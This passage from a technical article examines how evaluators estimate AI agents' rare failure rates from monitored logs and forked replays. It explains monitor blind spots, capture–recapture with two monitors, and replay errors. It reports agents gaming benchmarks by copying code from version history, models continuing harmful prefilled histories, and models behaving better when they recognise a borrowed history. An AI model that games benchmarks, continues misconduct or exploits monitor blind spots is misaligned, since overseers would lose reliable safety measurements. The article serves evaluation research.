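| Random draw | People, without errors | 0.349% |
| Monitor | People, without errors | 0.181% |
| Random draw | Monitor | 0.181% |
| Monitor | Monitor | 0.162% |

Random selection does not help if the grader has the same blind spot. The middle rows match because the monitor misses the same proportion of each kind of case at both stages. An evaluator who tried both methods might take the agreement as confirmation, even though both estimates are about half the true rate.

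In the last row, the quietly risky states cause 100 failures per 100,000 runs but contribute only about 0.01 recognised failures per 100,000 runs. If the company reads every failure the monitor reports, it can remove false alarms, as reviewers did in UK AISI's sabotage tests, but it will not recover the failures the monitor missed.

Reviewers can look for blind spots by comparing groups of runs, without deciding in advance what counts as misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group of runs has unusually many actions. A person then reads examples from those areas. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, one model stood out for reading the version history, from which it was copying the original code. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's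 score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

The table shows how many actions a person had to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Uniform random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope was much faster, but random sampling also worked well because these exploits were common. Hodoscope searches for differences between groups, so it can miss a behaviour that all groups share equally. It also ranks actions instead of drawing them with known probabilities, so it can reveal a blind spot but not measure how many failures it contains.

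### Human grades and limits on the judge's errors

The correction for a judge's errors mentioned earlier uses its sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate, and its false-positive rate, which is one minus its specificity:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the third row of the earlier table, the monitor reports failures in 0.181% of randomly chosen forks. It detects 52% of all failures and raises no false alarms, so the corrected failure rate is 0.181% ÷ 0.52, or 0.349%.

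People can estimate these error rates by grading a random subset of all the forks. Grading only forks from flagged states would bring back partial verification bias. The monitor would seem to detect 89% of failures, and the corrected rate would be 0.203%, still 42% too low.

A random subset contains few failures to learn from. People would find three or four failures among 1,000 random forks. Suppose they find four, two of which the monitor had recognised. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, suggest using such counts to set a plausible range for each error rate, then estimating the failure rate within those ranges. Their method would put the monitor's true-positive rate between 27% and 73%, with 75% probability. If there are no false alarms and the reported rate is exactly 0.181%, the true failure rate would be between 0.25% and 0.67%.

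In tests, this method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unstratified methods. A version with separate limits for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both are most useful when there are few human grades. If the limits exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate will be biased. The method also assumes that the human-graded cases and the rest are independent samples of the same model's responses, so it does not correct for states that the selection left out.

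The company can also set a cruder limit without a range. If it assumes that the monitor recognises at least half of all failures, the true rate can be at most twice the reported one, or 0.36%. This is barely above the true rate of 0.349%, so a slightly more optimistic assumption would have produced a limit that was too low.

### Counting failures with two monitors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called *capture–recapture*. An evaluator can do something similar by letting two monitors search the same finished runs:

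estimated failures = (found by first monitor × found by second monitor) ÷ found by both

The formula works if each monitor is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other finds it. The running example has 349 failures among its 100,000 finished runs. Suppose the first monitor finds 90% of the failures from visibly risky states and 1% of the others, about 181 in total, and people confirm every case. The table shows what happens with three different second monitors.

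| Second monitor | Failures it finds | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half of every kind | 175 | 91 | 349 |
| Finds 80% from visibly risky states, 2% of others | 163 | 144 | 205 |
| Finds 90% from quietly risky states, 1% of others | 92 | 2.7 | about 6,200 |

Two similar monitors give an estimate 41% too low, because they mostly find the same obvious failures and the large overlap suggests that few are left. Two monitors with different specialities give an estimate almost 18 times too high, because their findings overlap so little. Most pairs of language-model monitors are probably more like the similar pair, since they tend to read the same text and have similar training.

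Applying the formula separately to each kind of state would help in principle. But the two similar monitors would find only about 0.02 quietly risky failures in common on average, so in practice there would be no overlap to use in estimating how many such failures exist.

People can share a monitor's blind spots too. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If this result is taken at face value, the capture–recapture formula would imply that the monitor misses nothing. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that the result is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

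Another option is to plant known failures in the logs and count how many the monitor flags. This avoids depending on a second detector, but the planted failures have to be as hard to spot as real ones and have to pass through every stage. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters. If a monitor flagged 90% of planted failures and a second filter discarded half of those, 45% would reach a person.

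GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. Without the monitored fraction, outsiders cannot calculate even Manski's worst-case bounds.

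## When the fork does not restore everything that mattered

All the corrections so far assume that a fork differs from the original continuation only in its random draws. But logs often leave out things that affected the agent, such as a server outage, a fault in a tool or what the user intended. If one of these also made the monitor more likely to flag the state, forks from flagged states will fail at a different rate from the original runs. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the failure rate measured in the forks is already wrong.

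### A fault that disappears on replay

In the running example, suppose all the visibly risky states occur because the credential server goes down, which stops the agent's own credential from working. The server stays down for the rest of the run. The saved state contains the rejected login but not the condition of the server. By the time the evaluators fork the state, the server is working again. The agent retries its own credential and rarely needs its colleague's, so the failure rate from these states falls from 20% to 1%.

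| Credential server in the original run | Runs | Flagged | Failures in the original runs | Failures with one fork per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 10 |
| Working | 99,000 | 990 | 149 | 149 |

The outage raises the flag rate from 1% to 90% and the failure rate from 0.15% to 20%, but the forks don't reproduce it. Flagged runs fail 9.60% of the time in the log, while forks from them fail 0.56% of the time. Weighting the forks by the correct selection probabilities gives an estimated failure rate of 0.159%, less than half the true rate of 0.349%.

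The error in the unweighted rate has two parts:

fork rate − overall failure rate = (fork rate − original rate, among chosen states) + (original rate among chosen states − overall failure rate)

The first bracket is the *replay error* and the second is the selection error. Here they are −9.05 and +9.25 percentage points, so they nearly cancel, and the unweighted 0.56% is close to the true value only by luck. Weighting removes the selection error but not the replay error.

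If the monitor chose states using only what came before them, the evaluators could weight the original continuations instead of the forks, which would give the correct 0.349%. They would still need forks to test a new version of the agent, which has no original continuations.

Replay can also add faults. Suppose the evaluators reproduce the outage correctly, but expired logins in their sandbox cause the same problem in 1% of forks from the other 99,000 states. If a fifth of the affected forks fail, the weighted estimate rises to 0.55%.

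Errors of this kind are plausible for real agents. Williams and colleagues' largest forecast errors came from the replay environment, and they note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Their tool simulator can reproduce a temporary fault because it has access to the original run.

A fork does not have to repeat the random events that followed the logged state in the original run. If a tool fails at random 5% of the time, forks can draw new failures at the same rate, because p(s) averages over what could happen next. But an outage that had already begun at the logged state is part of that state, so the fork has to restore it.

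### What the user wanted, and what the chooser knew

No snapshot contains a real user's intentions. Nakash and colleagues could save everything relevant to their simulated conversations, including the user simulator's context and the random seed, because a language model played the user from a written backstory. Even then, a judge found that 28% of the simulator's original messages on airline tasks missed the task's intent. With real logs, an evaluator also has to guess the backstory. If a monitor flags accounts with a record of abuse and the simulator then plays a cooperative customer, the forks will make those conversations look safer than they were.

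The account's record creates a second problem if the monitor can see it but the evaluator cannot. Weights based only on the conversation will then be wrong even if the replay is perfect, as they were with the monitor keyed to quiet risk.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that if such a hidden variable influences a series of decisions, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if a hidden condition makes a state 1.5 times as likely to survive each of ten rounds of selection, states with that condition will be over-represented by a factor of about 58.

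### The transport assumption

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* formally analyzes evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records how often it gets past. A "success" means the agent does the dangerous thing, and a "clean sheet" is a record with no successes. The paper calculates how many clean tests an evaluator needs to put an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes the whole task within a given number of attempts.

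The calculation requires that the next attempt be no more likely to succeed than an attempt from the prepared state, whatever has happened before, including anything in the agent's memory or the surrounding software. The paper's *transport assumption* is that deployment meets the calculation's conditions with the probabilities measured in the tests. The tests do not check this assumption, which can fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts, finds a route that skips a milestone, or benefits from a hidden condition that lasts throughout the run.

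Tests can match the average success rate at each milestone and still give the wrong probability of completing the whole task. In the paper's example, a task has two milestones, and a hidden variable is favourable in a share r of deployments. When it is favourable, every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt fails. Tests from fresh prepared states find a success rate of r at each milestone, and multiplying these rates gives an estimated probability of r² that the agent completes both in two attempts. The true probability is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 1%, the estimate is one completion in 10,000 deployments, but the true rate is one in 100.

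Multilevel splitting would avoid this error if its snapshots were complete, because every copy at the second milestone would inherit the favourable condition from a run that had passed the first. The second stage's success rate would then be 100%, and multiplying it by the first stage's success rate would give r.

The paper also reanalyses a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten runs at each milestone. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. But if all attempts in a deployment share a hidden cause, as in the two-milestone example, forty failed runs only rule out a completion probability above 8.8%.

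### What snapshots leave out

Many agent systems save less than the full environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some frameworks use Git, a version-control tool, to undo file changes but leave running programs as they are. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes the reverse, where restarting a container (an isolated software environment) discards whatever was in memory. The agent's context could then mention a server that is no longer running.

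Copies restored from the same snapshot can match one another and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored each of 24 states five times, using a benchmark in which tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not saved the position of the random-number generator behind the tool failures, and saving it removed every difference.

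An evaluator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was exact. The copies also had the same sequence of tool failures, so fifty such forks would sample the tool's behaviour only once, and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found hidden differences that matter more for the running example. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. In one case, two replay methods produced the same printed outputs, database changes and final verdict, but the agent's current login token matched an earlier one in the first replay and differed from it in the second. When Liu and Lu added a step that logged out and then reused the earlier token, the first replay rejected it and the second accepted it.

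Discarding runs that replay imperfectly can also introduce selection bias. With the default settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed all of Liu and Lu's checks. These included all 41 runs with at most one login, but only one of the 30 runs with more. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised the number that passed to 68. Most of the original rejections were for harmless differences in the text of a token's expiry. If agents fail more often in long, complicated runs, an evaluator who kept only the 42 would underestimate the failure rate.

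### Forking with a different model

Developers often fork an old model's states with a new model, as OpenAI does when it simulates a deployment. The results estimate the new model's p(s) in situations the old model reached. Suppose a new agent in the running example has the same p(s) as the old one in every state but loads the colleague's credential file twice as often. Its overall failure rate would be 0.449%, but a perfect replay of the old agent's states would give 0.349%.

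In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) forked software-repair runs by two models and continued them with either the same model or the other one. In forks 30% of the way through a run, the other model's first action differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 35% of forks for one model and 6% for the other, even with the temperature set to zero. The original continuation is therefore poor evidence of what a new model would do, and researchers need forks with the original model to separate the effect of the new model from ordinary variation.

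The new model also receives a history that it did not write. That history can make failure more likely if the model imitates the earlier misbehaviour, or less likely if it detects that something is wrong.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested the first possibility on 17 models with a benchmark called HistoryAnchor-100. Each of its 100 scenarios describes three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. The model then chooses from two safe options, such as reporting the problem, and two unsafe ones that continue or escalate the misconduct. In the clean condition, the instructions only ask for a choice. The primed condition adds one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history.

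| Model | Unsafe choices, clean | Unsafe choices, primed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The extra sentence had little effect without a harmful history. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time. When one of the three was harmful, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafely every time, while GPT-5.5 did so in at most 3% of scenarios. When two were harmful, GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe choices reached 76%.

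This suggests that forks from another model's misconduct can overstate how often a new model would fail in its own runs, where it might never have taken the first harmful steps. But the size of the bias depends heavily on the instructions. Several models made no unsafe choices in the clean condition, so there is no sign that the history alone pushed them towards harm. An agent's real instructions could have a similar effect to the extra sentence if, for example, they tell it to carry on with an agreed plan.

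The scenarios are also much simpler than real runs. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the histories by hand, turned reasoning off where possible, and recorded a single choice instead of letting the model act. Rearranging the options also changed some rates in the clean condition. Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47%.

### Models that notice a borrowed history

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice a *prefill*, which is text that someone else has inserted as the model's own earlier output. They measured *detection*, where the model says when asked that the text is not its own, and *resistance*, where its continuation moves away from the position in the text.

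The main experiment used harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as liking indie games more than blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. When the inserted text appeared as reasoning, the model resisted it about half the time. In 32% to 40% of trials, the model detected the text or resisted it, but not both.

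Wang and colleagues also gave models 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent was doing something seriously wrong, a design similar to UK AISI's later sabotage test. When they asked Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, it answered no in 88% of cases. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time. If models behave well partly because they recognise the history as foreign, such tests make them look safer than they are. In an extreme case, a model might continue misconduct 10% of the time when it takes the history as its own, but never when it recognises the history as borrowed. If it recognised 88% of borrowed histories, it would continue the misconduct in 1.2% of forks.

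The real effect is probably smaller. Models almost never mentioned the inserted text unless someone asked, although they could have reacted to it without saying so. The 88% figure also has no control group, because Wang and colleagues could not easily get Opus 4.5 to produce comparable misconduct of its own. Opus 4.5 may have disowned the messages just because they were bad. In a separate test with questions about ethics and alignment, its resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its detection accuracy fell almost to chance. If a model rejects harmful behaviour whoever started it, forks from a borrowed history may give roughly the right failure rate.

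Some of the clues came from the test software. One tool had added hidden formatting tags to the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for thinking the messages were not its own. Writing style also mattered. When the inserted text imitated examples of the model's own answers, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for direct answers. Resistance fell less, so hiding the source of the text does not guarantee natural behaviour.

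Asking a model about prefills can also change the result. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own text. Its test tells the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its answer. Wang and colleagues found that such warnings increase detection and resistance, but also false alarms.

### Measuring the replay error

The most direct check is to apply the earlier comparison between forks and original continuations to randomly chosen states, using the original model. The sample should include states that the chooser passed over.

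The check works best where failures are common. In the outage example, 200 random flagged states would have about 19 failures in the log and one in the forks. But 1,000 unflagged states would have about two failures in the log and two in the forks. To detect a replay fault that doubled the failure rate of unflagged states, the company would need roughly 13,700 forks and the same number of graded originals.

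Comparing common events requires far fewer forks than comparing rare ones. Ten forks from outage states would be enough to show that the agent's own credential works again. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grades matched in all 24 states even when the tool results did not, so comparing only the grades would have missed the error.

Evaluators can prevent many replay errors by saving the whole environment at the fork point, including running programs, login tokens, the clock, and any fault in progress. They should also report how well the replay worked separately from the failure rate and any correction for selection. Gonuguntla, for example, reports that 707 of 708 forks reproduced the recorded return codes exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often the replayed agent repeats the recorded action, since model outputs on shared servers can vary even with the randomness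 setting at zero.

Even a perfect score on such a check covers only what the check compares. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports that the recorded history matched in all 1,608 of its replay attempts, but notes that some of the remaining variation may come from external systems that the replay did not cover. Failure rates can also match because two errors cancel out. And if a hidden fault affected only 10 of the company's 100,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all 10 about 90% of the time.

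Checks with the original model also cannot show how a new model reacts to a history it did not write, because the original model wrote that history. They do not test parts of the environment that the original model never used, either. If the new model calls a different tool, that tool may behave unrealistically even though every earlier comparison matched. Once the new model has completed some runs of its own, perhaps in a limited release, the company can fork those runs and compare the results with forks from similar states in the old logs.
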